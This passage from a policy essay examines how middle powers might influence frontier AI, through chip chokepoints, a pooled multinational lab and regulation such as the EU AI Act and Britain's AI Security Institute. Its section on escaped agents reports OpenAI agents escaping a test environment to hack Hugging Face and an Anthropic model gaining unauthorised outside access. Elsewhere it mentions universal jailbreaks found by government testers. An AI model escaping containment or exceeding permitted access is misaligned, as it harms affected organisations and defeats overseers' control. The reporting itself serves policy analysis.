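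This works only if American officials believe a cut-off is possible, even if nobody mentions it. Dylan's interviews suggest that in 2022–24 they did not. They might take the possibility more seriously now that AI companies need far more chips and allies trust Washington less, but the way Congress has handled the MATCH Act gives little sign of it.

A single supplier still seems better off not openly using its position. When Japan did so, it led Korea to replace one of the materials, and the Netherlands could expect quick and painful retaliation from Washington if it did the same. Supplying something essential already brings in money and gives a government a place in negotiations over export controls. It may also make Washington a little more reluctant to cut off the country's access to AI, which would help the country avoid coercion.

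These disputes are a poor test of whether a country could use its bargaining power to influence how AI is developed. They were about forced labour, the ownership of a chipmaker and sales to China, and none of the supplier governments asked for anything about how American companies train or test their models. A modest request of that kind, such as letting foreign inspectors examine a model before its release, might have a better chance, because Washington would be giving up much less than if it dropped its chip controls.

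## Could middle powers build a frontier model together?

A country with its own frontier model would not need to bargain for access to someone else's. Few middle powers, if any, could pay for one alone, so most serious proposals split the cost among several countries. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues argued in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that a partnership of middle powers could reach the frontier and that its members' sovereignty depended on trying. Seven months later, Anton Leicht estimated that such a project would cost $500 billion. He expected some readers to treat his figure as a plan and others to treat it as proof that the project would never happen.

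### The case for pooling

Abecassis and colleagues start from the choice middle powers face between depending on foreign models and falling behind without them. A dependent country has to trust its supplier not to copy its data, hold back the best versions or cut off the service.

They compare four ways of getting frontier AI. Importing closed models costs little at first, but the supplier can withdraw them. Open-weight models are cheap too, but they trail the frontier, and security agencies may stop developers from publishing the most dangerous ones. National champions, meaning AI companies that each government backs separately, duplicate one another's data centres and still fall short of the frontier. They rate only a multinational partnership well on capability, sovereignty and cost. The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets three options with known faults against one that nobody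 has tried.

The economic argument for building a model together is better. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a companion article on the OECD's website, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. The Blueprint projects that a training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028. If ten countries split that equally, each would pay $660 million. If each trained its own model, they would spend $66 billion in total on ten similar models. Either way, each country would have to pay for the chips that serve its own users.

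Pooling might also help members recruit researchers and obtain data. The figure of 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers comes from Google Scholar profiles tagged "machine learning". Abecassis and colleagues think that high salaries and an ethical mission could bring home many of the researchers who now work in the United States. Members could also split the cost of expert labelling, and companies might share industrial data in return for preferential access. The shared data would probably help more with models for factories and hospitals than with general-purpose ones.

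### What later events have overtaken

The Blueprint assumes that costs will keep growing at past rates, which were 2.4 times a year for the leading training run and 1.9 times for the leading computing cluster. On that basis, it projects that the leading cluster in 2026 will cost $5.7 billion. According to Leicht in *The Moonshot*, by June 2026 Anthropic was paying xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent a cluster. Five months of that rent would more than cover the projected purchase price. The comparison is rough because rents are high during a shortage, but the projection was probably much too low.

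Europe's public data centres are also late. Abecassis and colleagues expected five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. According to ERA Portal Austria (2025), the European Commission still planned in December 2025 to invite formal bids in early 2026. It opened the tender on 30 July, and Brookings reports that the first sites should start work around mid-2028. The tender covers up to seven sites and €30 billion, of which up to €10 billion would be public money. But Stan (2026) found that only about €1 billion had been committed.

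Even if built on schedule, the gigafactories would have been small by current standards. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, has roughly the computing power of 2.3 H100s. Five sites with 100,000 Blackwells each would provide about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, while OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Newer chips would raise the European figure, but OpenAI will also be buying them.

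Abecassis and colleagues also point to DeepSeek and Mistral as proof that clever methods can make up for a lack of money. Leicht considers the low cost figures quoted for Chinese models misleading, because they cover only the final training run and leave out other expenses, such as the AI agents that now do much of a developer's research.

The Blueprint's political forecast has proved more accurate than its budget. The Blueprint warned that suppliers might restrict access to frontier models, and the US government did so seven months later.

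### What $500 billion would buy

Leicht's estimate covers four years. He says he is not an expert on chips or data centres and claims only that the figure is the right order of magnitude.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips, with data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit political opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
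| Temporary compute until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity, power plants and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

The political payments, which Leicht openly calls bribes, would include subsidised electricity for industry, money for regions that host data centres, and dividends for people the project harms.

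Two of the smaller figures in Leicht's $500 billion budget look wrong, though neither matters much at that scale. He allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the $5–8 million a year he suggests for each, they would cost $3–4.8 billion over four years. His $3 billion for energy looks too low. The data centres would need 5 to 6 gigawatts, and running at a full 5.5 gigawatts for a single year would use about 48 terawatt-hours, which costs $3.9 billion at $80 per megawatt-hour.

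The number of chips matters far more. Three million Blackwells provide as much compute as about 7 million H100s, four times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled every year, as in Epoch AI's naive calculation, it would reach that level by the end of 2026, while the coalition could take four years to get there. Leicht answers that the project could manage with less, since it wouldn't have millions of customers to serve at first. That helps, but he also assumes that American developers will keep adding compute, so $500 billion may be closer to the minimum than to a safe budget.

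The project would cost $125 billion a year if the spending were spread evenly. Leicht considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely members. Their combined GDP is about $25 trillion, so they would pay about 0.5% of GDP. If Britain, Japan and South Korea joined, the share would fall to about 0.35%. Rich countries could afford this, and Leicht notes that they spent hundreds of billions protecting their economies from Covid and the energy crisis. But the EU has no easy way to raise the money. Its share, in proportion to GDP, would be about €90 billion a year, nearly half of its annual budget. Brookings points out that every member state must agree to changes to that budget, and that opponents would probably challenge new common borrowing in court.

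Five American companies plan to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, an average of more than $140 billion each. The whole coalition would spend slightly less per year than the average company in this group. Those companies also have cloud and advertising businesses to pay for their data centres, whereas the coalition would depend mostly on taxpayers until it had something to sell.

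### American chips, American pressure

Both proposals rely on American hardware. Abecassis and colleagues concede in a note that, in practice, having enough computing power means having American chips. Washington could therefore stop the project by refusing to license the chips.

Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" in case the United States blocks chip sales. The members would respond by restricting exports of chipmaking machines and materials that American AI developers need. The threat would be aimed partly at Nvidia, which needs those supplies and would also like another large customer. Nvidia could then lobby Washington to leave the project alone. Leicht argues that this is a modest demand, since the American government would only have to allow a sale.

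This protection has a major weakness, though. Leicht doubts that Japan, South Korea or Britain would reliably join, because they depend on Washington for their security. Without Japan and South Korea, the coalition would have ASML's machines but not the photoresist or most of the memory chips. Halting ASML's exports would take a long time to affect American developers, while a new lab would need its chips immediately. Leicht also expects Washington to tolerate the project partly because it won't take the project seriously. That tolerance would disappear as soon as the project began to succeed, although by then the coalition would own many chips, which are harder to switch off than a rented model.

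The lab would also depend on Americans for know-how. Leicht wants most of its technical staff to come from frontier developers, because these hires would bring unpublished methods. He calls this "somewhat legal industrial espionage" and warns that it will work less well as companies limit which secrets each employee knows. The need for unpublished methods makes the Blueprint's count of famous researchers less relevant, since a highly cited professor may never have trained a frontier model.

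Access to AI agents could be an even bigger problem. Leicht expects agents to make up most of a frontier developer's workforce in 2027, and Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for building rival ones. If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, as METR estimated, a newcomer with weaker agents would be trying to catch up with developers whose lead grows faster each year. Leicht hopes an American company would sell the project access to its agents for the first 18 months, before the US government noticed how well the project was doing.

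Leicht thinks the lab could deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, came close to the frontier in roughly that time, so the timetable is not absurd. But xAI answered to one very rich owner instead of dozens of governments, and by mid-2026 it was renting out its computers to Anthropic. Staying at the frontier takes steady revenue as well as a good model. Leicht suggests that members might have to provide that revenue by pushing their own companies to buy from the lab, which would hurt those companies if the model was worse than American ones.

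### What exists so far

No current project is close to this size. Europe's best-known AI developer is Mistral, a Paris company. Investors valued it at €11.7 billion in September 2025, when ASML became its largest shareholder. Mistral still trains models, but it has also moved into running data centres and hosting other companies' models. According to Brookings, it relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers.

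In 2026 Canada's Cohere agreed to buy Germany's Aleph Alpha. In *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, Goldman (2026) describes the deal as part of a wider effort to offer alternatives to the two leading countries. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay in favour of national AI labs, describes it as the kind of merger that happens when smaller companies struggle to compete. Both could be right. Leicht would buy roughly half of the middle powers' AI industry for $25 billion. He wants its engineers but not its brands, which he thinks have lost credibility with top researchers.

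Japan's Noetra has 44 investors, including Sony, SoftBank and Honda. It is developing models for robots and factories, with a multimodal model planned for around fiscal year 2028 and a robotics model for around 2030. It plans to build a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which is less than 1% of the number in Leicht's plan, though they are a newer type. In South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, Korean consortia compete for public support. Four Korean models released in the first half of 2026 made Epoch AI's list of notable models, which is impressive for the money. South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory but still buys its leading AI processors from Nvidia.

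The nearest thing to a joint lab is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It will be a non-profit research lab that combines public computing time with private money. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports private commitments of €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion, with work expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

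If that money has to last five years, EFAI will have about €200 million a year, roughly one five-hundredth of the annual budget in Leicht's plan. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a news summary written by AI, gives EFAI's computing time as 100 million GPU-hours a year. That is enough to run about 11,400 chips around the clock, less than half the number in Germany's Jupiter supercomputer. EFAI appears to have grown out of a Franco-German plan, and if so, it started eight months after the late-March launch that Bertuzzi (2026) expected in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*.

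The EU and its members are also funding separate efforts. The Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge will pay for one project to train a large European model, according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026). According to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026), Germany has given its innovation agency, SPRIND, €125 million for a programme to create new AI labs. SPRIND hopes to create three. These programmes may well produce good research, but they divide the talent and money that the Blueprint proposed pooling.

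The economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager want to go much further. They back a strategy that would give Europe 15% of the world's AI compute by 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*). The Blueprint put the EU's share at about 5%, so Europe would have to roughly triple its share of a total that is growing very fast.

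### Specialise, follow or invent

Brookings recommends "modular sovereignty" instead of a single effort to reach the frontier. Countries would pool the parts of AI development that need scale, such as large training runs, computing centres and testing, and each would decide how to use the results. They would accept some dependence on suppliers for everything else, as long as they could switch between them.

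Middle powers would concentrate on AI for physical equipment in power grids, hospitals, railways and ports. Chinese companies are already strong competitors in this field, and China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Brookings therefore advises middle powers to sell to buyers who care which country's laws govern the supplier, rather than compete on price. A hospital network, for example, may refuse a Chinese control system however cheap it is.

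Governments could create this market through their own purchases. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. If they committed 1% of that to shared AI systems, suppliers could count on €20 billion a year, twice the public money in the gigafactory tender. Airbus had binding orders from launch customers. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, set up committees and technical standards, but no single organisation had to deliver a product.

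This plan suits countries that mainly want useful AI at home and some protection from coercion. It would give them little influence over frontier models. Brookings estimates that a credible version would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, so it isn't clearly cheaper than Leicht's project.

*Against Comparative Advantage* proposes the more modest target of staying a little behind the frontier. Each country would build a state-backed lab that improves on the best open-weight models and serves as a fallback if American access fails. The labs could cooperate and perhaps merge later. The essay compares this to South Korea's steel industry. In 1969 the World Bank concluded that Korea had no comparative advantage in steel, but by 1981 it called the Korean company POSCO the world's most efficient producer. Catching up in AI would be harder than this comparison suggests. POSCO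 got technical help from Japanese steelmakers, and steelmaking changed slowly enough for a newcomer to catch up, whereas frontier AI developers guard their methods and release new models every few months.

Leicht sees little point in following. If Washington withholds the best models and they turn out to be decisive, a second-best model won't protect anyone. If it doesn't, importing them is cheaper. He also expects following to become harder, since developers can't copy a model they never see.

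His argument leaves out the case that has happened, a short loss of access to models that were useful but not decisive. A fallback is valuable in that case, but countries can already download Chinese open-weight models for free. A government lab therefore adds most where officials don't trust Chinese software, or if Chinese companies stop publishing them. That may justify a few specialised models for defence and intelligence agencies, but it is a weak reason for every middle power to build a general-purpose one.

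Other researchers hope to avoid the race for compute by finding a better approach. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal, is trying to develop AI that helps people understand the world without pursuing goals of its own. SPRIND also wants to leapfrog today's language models instead of competing with them, according to Kooperation international's *European Sovereignty in AI*, and EFAI will study new designs such as models of the physical world.

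Leicht calls such projects long shots. He thinks an American developer with more chips would probably find the new approach first, and could quickly adopt it even if it didn't. Middle powers can produce breakthroughs, but keeping the benefits is harder. In 2012 a small team in Toronto used two ordinary graphics cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the modern boom in AI. Google bought the team's company the following year. LawZero, however, is looking for a safer way to build AI. If it found one and American companies copied it, a Canadian lab would have changed how frontier AI is developed without owning a frontier model.

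### All or nothing?

Abecassis and colleagues say the investment "is not all-or-nothing", because a partnership that fell short of the frontier would still train experts, collect good data and leave its members with useful data centres. But Leicht thinks such a project will turn into another company seeking subsidies, and he accuses the European Commission of repeatedly watering down good ideas.

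They are partly talking about different aims. Better experts and data centres would help a country use AI at home, even if its model ranked fifth. But they would not protect it if the United States cut off access to models that nobody else could match, which is the danger that concerns Leicht. Half of his budget might buy much less than half of the protection against that danger.

guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, worries that Leicht's price will persuade governments to do nothing. He would first unite the same countries around their chokepoints, such as Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory chips, and bargain for access to American models. If Washington broke up this coalition, its members would have learned cheaply that they could not have held a lab together either. If it survived, it could go on to build one.

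Testing the coalition before spending $500 billion is sensible, but a test that involved an open threat would give the United States a reason and the time to replace its suppliers, which would weaken the coercion shield before the lab needed it. guywj concedes that ASML has given the Dutch almost no real leverage so far. A safer test might be to ask governments for binding financial commitments, which would show how serious they were without threatening anyone.

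Caffarra rejects the premise they share. She ridicules the belief that frontier models are the core of all economic value and that Europe will be finished within five years without them. If she is right, the project would be an enormous waste. Leicht shares some of that doubt. He still prefers access deals, and thinks the project is right only if frontier AI proves decisive and Washington proves unreliable. Waiting to find out is risky, however, because the data centres take years to build.

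Even if they succeeded, the members would not control what OpenAI or DeepSeek builds. They could decide how their own lab trained and tested its models, and the Blueprint suggests that a responsible lab might attract researchers, so that other developers would have to improve their practices to win them back. The lab would also add another competitor to the race. Ben Harack, one of the Blueprint's authors, argues on the University of Oxford's website that middle powers acting together could be a strong third voice between the United States and China. A working frontier model would probably get them heard in any negotiation over AI, but it's less clear that anyone would have to do what they asked.

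### Who would run the lab?

Abecassis and colleagues want member governments to oversee the lab while its managers run it day to day, because long searches for consensus have slowed earlier international projects. They leave open whether the lab would license its models to members or publish them. Brookings suggests each member's access should depend on its contributions, and major decisions should require a supermajority so that no single country could dominate or block them.

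Each member's influence would depend heavily on the voting rules. If votes followed GDP in a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia, and the EU voted as a bloc, the EU would have about 84% of the votes and could outvote the other two on everything. If EU countries voted separately, Germany and France together would have about a third, roughly enough to block any decision that needed two-thirds. One vote per country would avoid this, but Germany would pay many times more than Malta for the same vote.

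Leicht would concentrate authority much more. Perhaps seven founders would lead the lab, each paid hundreds of millions of dollars, and every member government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with them. He argues that this is the only structure known to produce frontier models. It also resembles the companies that weakened their promises under pressure, but it would also have the backing of several governments and their security services. Seven founders and a few ministers could control a technology that their parliaments barely understood. A secret loyalty built into the model could reach every member's ministries and armed forces at once.

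Governments would have one advantage over OpenAI's board in 2023, because they would own the lab and could host its data centres in several countries, so rebellious managers could not take the computers with them. But they would also have staked their money and reputations on the lab's success, which would make them poor judges of whether its next model is too dangerous to release. They would need a separate inspector with its own budget and the power to stop a release.

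The "Airbus for AI" described in the Taipei Times (2025) would limit the lab's power in a different way, by giving its models away. An international public-private lab would train a family of base models that companies and universities everywhere could build on, so nobody could pressure others by threatening to cut off access. But each government would be tempted to let the others pay for something it could get for free, and nobody could recall a model that turned out to be dangerous. The lab could publish its weaker models and keep the most capable ones under joint control, but then a small group would again decide who gets the best AI.

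## Do laws and testing outside the US and China change what developers do?

Any company that sells AI to the EU's roughly 450 million residents must follow EU law, even if the company is based elsewhere. The EU can therefore impose requirements on OpenAI or Google without building a frontier model or withholding lithography machines. But developers might meet those requirements only in the EU.

### The Brussels effect

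The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules for the world through its market. *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) describes two forms. In the de facto form, companies apply EU rules in all their markets because running several versions of a product would cost more. In the de jure form, other governments copy the rules, sometimes because local companies already follow them and lobby for their adoption.

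Bradford gives five conditions for the effect. The regulator needs a market that companies can't afford to leave, institutions that can write and enforce rules, and the political will to make those rules strict. It must also regulate something that is unlikely to move abroad to escape the rules, such as consumers rather than investors' money. Lastly, companies must find it difficult or unprofitable to divide their production between markets.

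The EU has a large market, and its AI Act is one of the world's strictest AI laws. Its institutions have decades of experience regulating foreign companies, but little with frontier models. European customers will stay in Europe, but most frontier laboratories are in the United States and China, so the EU has more control over finished products than over experiments. How easily a developer can offer a separate version of its product in the EU depends on the rule.

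### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to regulators and to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-weight models get a partial exemption.

Developers of the most advanced models have further duties because these models may pose "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists examples such as chemical and biological incidents, cyber attacks and loss of control. Developers must test for these risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. The law presumes a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold,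 *Studying AI Act Mentions*, 2026).

A code of practice, drafted by independent experts, fills in the details. Companies can choose whether to sign it. Euronews (2025) reported 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Anthropic also signed, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes no major Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act, and they can expect more requests for information, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

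The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and, if those are not enough, examine the model, including its source code. It can require a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

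The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph puts this at more than €9 billion. But for a company that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe, 3% of worldwide turnover is only about eight weeks of European sales, so an order to withdraw its main model there could soon cost more than the maximum fine.

The AI Office is small for this job. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect. The organisation Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Sixty outside experts also advise the office. The office says it prefers to start with technical discussions and to use its formal powers only if those fail.

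### Serving Europe separately, late or not at all

A developer that dislikes an EU rule can leave the market, make a separate European version of its product, or follow the rule everywhere. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung expected at least part of the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, to change products outside Europe. They thought this was most likely where a separate version would require a fundamental change early in development.

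A developer is unlikely to train a second frontier model just for Europe, because training is the most expensive early step. Adding a filter for European users is far cheaper. The table applies this reasoning to several kinds of rule.

| Rule | Could a developer comply only in Europe? | Likely effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Label chatbots and AI-made content | Yes, according to the user's location | Small |
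| Block a particular use | Usually, with a filter or a product setting | Small |
| Exclude certain training data | Only by training another model | Large, if the EU enforces the rule |
| Test for dangerous abilities | No, if it sells the same model everywhere | The results apply to every market |
| Protect the model's parameters from theft | Hardly, since a stolen copy works anywhere | Large |

The rules that matter most for catastrophic risk are therefore the hardest to confine to Europe. But the Act can't control what a developer does in other markets after seeing its test results, so a company that found a model too dangerous could withhold it from Europeans and sell it to everyone else.

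Developers can also delay releasing a model in Europe or withhold it. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. The UK figure was 7%, according to Euronews (2026). Meta delayed or withheld 26% of its releases in the EU, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus web app arrived there 71 days late.

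Regulation, mostly data-protection law, was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Britain kept similar data-protection rules after leaving the EU but has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the British delays fit this explanation. However, GovAI had to infer the reasons from public sources, and companies may prefer to blame a regulator for delays that have other causes.

A delayed EU launch is close to the opposite of a Brussels effect, because Europeans wait while everyone else gets an unchanged product. In October 2024 OpenAI launched a new voice mode for ChatGPT in Britain but not in the EU. According to Taylor Wessing (2024), reports linked the decision to the AI Act, and the press pointed to the Act's limits on systems that infer emotions. EU subscribers got the voice mode later that month. Meta went further the same year and withheld from the EU a Llama model that could handle images and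 sound, as Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* reported.

No leading American developer has left Europe altogether. In 2023, according to DW, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised only to try to comply with the EU's upcoming AI Act. OpenAI stayed and later signed the Act's code of practice.

Leaving the European market may cost a developer less when chips are scarce, because it can sell the freed capacity elsewhere. Suppose a company has annual revenue of $50 billion, a fifth of it from Europe. If it left and the chips that had served Europeans stood idle, it would lose $10 billion a year. If it could sell 80% of that capacity elsewhere at the same price, it would lose only $2 billion, not much more than the maximum fine of $1.5 billion.

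### The investigation of escaped agents

The first serious test of the Act concerns events before any product reached the market. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. An Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations during another test.

In August the European Commission sent questions about safety, security and training to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission also called a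 special meeting of its scientific advisers on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not found that either company broke the law.

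The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, quotes the lawyer Barry Scannell as saying that the Act clearly doesn't cover testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as a system that someone has put into service. A Commission official replied that the EU won't police tests as such, but that the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

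Scannell's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "put into service". But the Commission has another argument, which doesn't depend on treating the escape as a release. Developers of the most advanced models have to assess and reduce the models' risks, and according to Stanciuc's report, the incidents could count as a failure to do so during internal research. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues more broadly that the Act may cover models that a company never releases.

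If the exemption covers everything that happens before release, the EU can regulate products but not the internal models with which an escape or a feedback loop would begin. Even under the Commission official's reading, the EU could act only after a model had escaped and caused harm in Europe.

### Has the Act changed anything yet?

OpenAI would probably have tightened its security even without the AI Act. Its slowdown in August came around the time the Commission sent its first requests, but OpenAI had also just suffered a very public failure, and it soon faced lawsuits and an investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission.

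Companies outside the EU know about the EU AI Act. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in the Brussels Times, cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mentioned the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, and more of these were American than any other nationality. But a company can mention a law without changing what it does. The article also notes that some American companies have responded to other EU rules by making Europe-only versions of their services.

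Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched Hugging Face, where developers share models and data, for mentions of the Act. They found only about 1,500 in more than four million project descriptions, a million discussions and 73 million updates. Most of the compliance statements identified who was responsible for obeying the law but didn't explain how they obeyed it. The study covers many hobbyists and small projects with few or no duties under the Act, so it provides little evidence about frontier developers.

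The EU's code of practice mostly consists of measures that at least some developers had already adopted. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared a draft with the published policies of more than a dozen companies and found precedents for the draft's measures. Anthropic's safety policy dates from 2023, two years before the code. California has also passed a law, SB 53, that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). An American company would now find it hard to drop its framework even if the EU repealed the AI Act.

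The EU's clearest effect is that companies that sign its code must give their frameworks to a public authority that can check them, demand more and impose fines. Companies that had been slower to write such policies may also have had to do more than the leaders. Neither change proves that models are safer. The code leaves developers considerable freedom to decide which risks are acceptable, and in February 2026 Anthropic, a signatory, still dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

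### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has relied on expertise instead of legal powers. In November 2023 it set up the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Developers let the institute's researchers test models under voluntary agreements, often before release. Developers sometimes also provide versions without the usual safeguards, so the researchers can measure what the model itself can do.

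This access came slowly. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not let the institute test models before release, five months after agreeing to do so. By the end of that year, the institute and its American counterpart had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before launch.

Some of the tests led developers to change their safeguards. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these led to engineering fixes. Anthropic reported the same month that British and American government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic responded by redesigning part of its safeguards instead of just blocking that technique.

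These cases are better evidence of outside influence than anything the AI Act has produced so far, because testers found specific flaws, which the developers then fixed. The companies' own testers might have found the same flaws later. Both companies benefit from looking cooperative, but they were admitting faults in their own products.

Safeguards have also improved more generally. In December 2025 the institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. They still broke the safeguards of every system they tested. The institute isn't responsible for the whole improvement, since developers also had commercial and legal reasons to make jailbreaks harder.

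The institute can't make developers hand over a model, fix it or stop its release. Google gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model to the public in March 2025, according to TIME, and faced no penalty. Britain's Labour government promised in 2024 to bring in binding rules for the most powerful models, but repeatedly put off the bill.

The repairs also came late in development. They made finished models harder to misuse but did not change which abilities developers chose to build. No developer has publicly said that it cancelled a model because of the institute's findings. A law that made testing a condition of sale would secure access to models more reliably. But Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so developers could more easily delay releasing their models there.

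### Summits, a scientific report and Korea's law

Britain also hosted the first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, probably had more effect on developers, because 16 companies promised that they would publish policies for managing severe risks by the Paris summit in February 2025.

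Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had such policies. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first in the days before the Paris summit. xAI published a draft. The timing suggests that these companies wrote their policies because of the deadline, but nobody can enforce the policies, and companies can change them whenever they like.

Governments asked less of developers at later summits. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, and Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. In New Delhi in February 2026, governments concentrated on spreading the benefits of AI and again made only voluntary promises. There is little sign that either summit changed how anyone trains or tests a frontier model.

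Bletchley also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. It gives governments a shared account of the evidence on risks and safeguards, which is particularly useful to countries with few experts of their own. The report puts no duties on developers and makes no policy recommendations, so it could affect developers only through governments that use it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's law, it sets stricter rules for riskier uses, and it has safety requirements for models trained with very large amounts of compute. It also requires large foreign companies to have a representative in Korea. The resemblance is some evidence of a de jure Brussels effect, although Korean legislators had worked on AI bills for years. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at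 least a year. The fine is unlikely to make a frontier developer comply, but the developer might do so to protect its reputation or its Korean sales.

### Dependence and American pressure

One objection to all these efforts is that a country without its own frontier models can only manage its dependence on foreign developers. It can tell them how to behave, but it can't make them supply anything, and it will hesitate to ban a model that its hospitals and cyber defences need. The EU's market did not get it early access to Anthropic's most powerful model, which arrived about three months late (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026).

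This is a strong argument against expecting regulation to protect a country from coercion, but a weaker one about how developers behave. Britain found flaws in models built by foreign-owned companies, and the developers fixed them. A regulator mainly needs people who can test a frontier model, and they cost far less than training one. Carrying out a threat is still difficult, because the larger the frontier premium, the more a country hurts itself by ordering a model off its market.

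Another objection is that the US government won't let the EU enforce its rules. The code of practice came out late, partly because of criticism from American companies and the Trump administration, according to *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025). *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that after the first companies signed, the administration accused the European Commission of forcing American firms to sign.

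In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay gained time without fixing the law's faults. American pressure was one cause, but the heads of 46 European companies had also asked the EU to "stop the clock". The EU's powers over general-purpose models, which affect the leading American developers most, still took effect on schedule.

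Europe's law on online platforms gives a better idea of what enforcement might bring. The European Commission opened a case against Elon Musk's platform X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. Within weeks, the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, and four other Europeans from entering the country. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke a harsher US response, such as tariffs.

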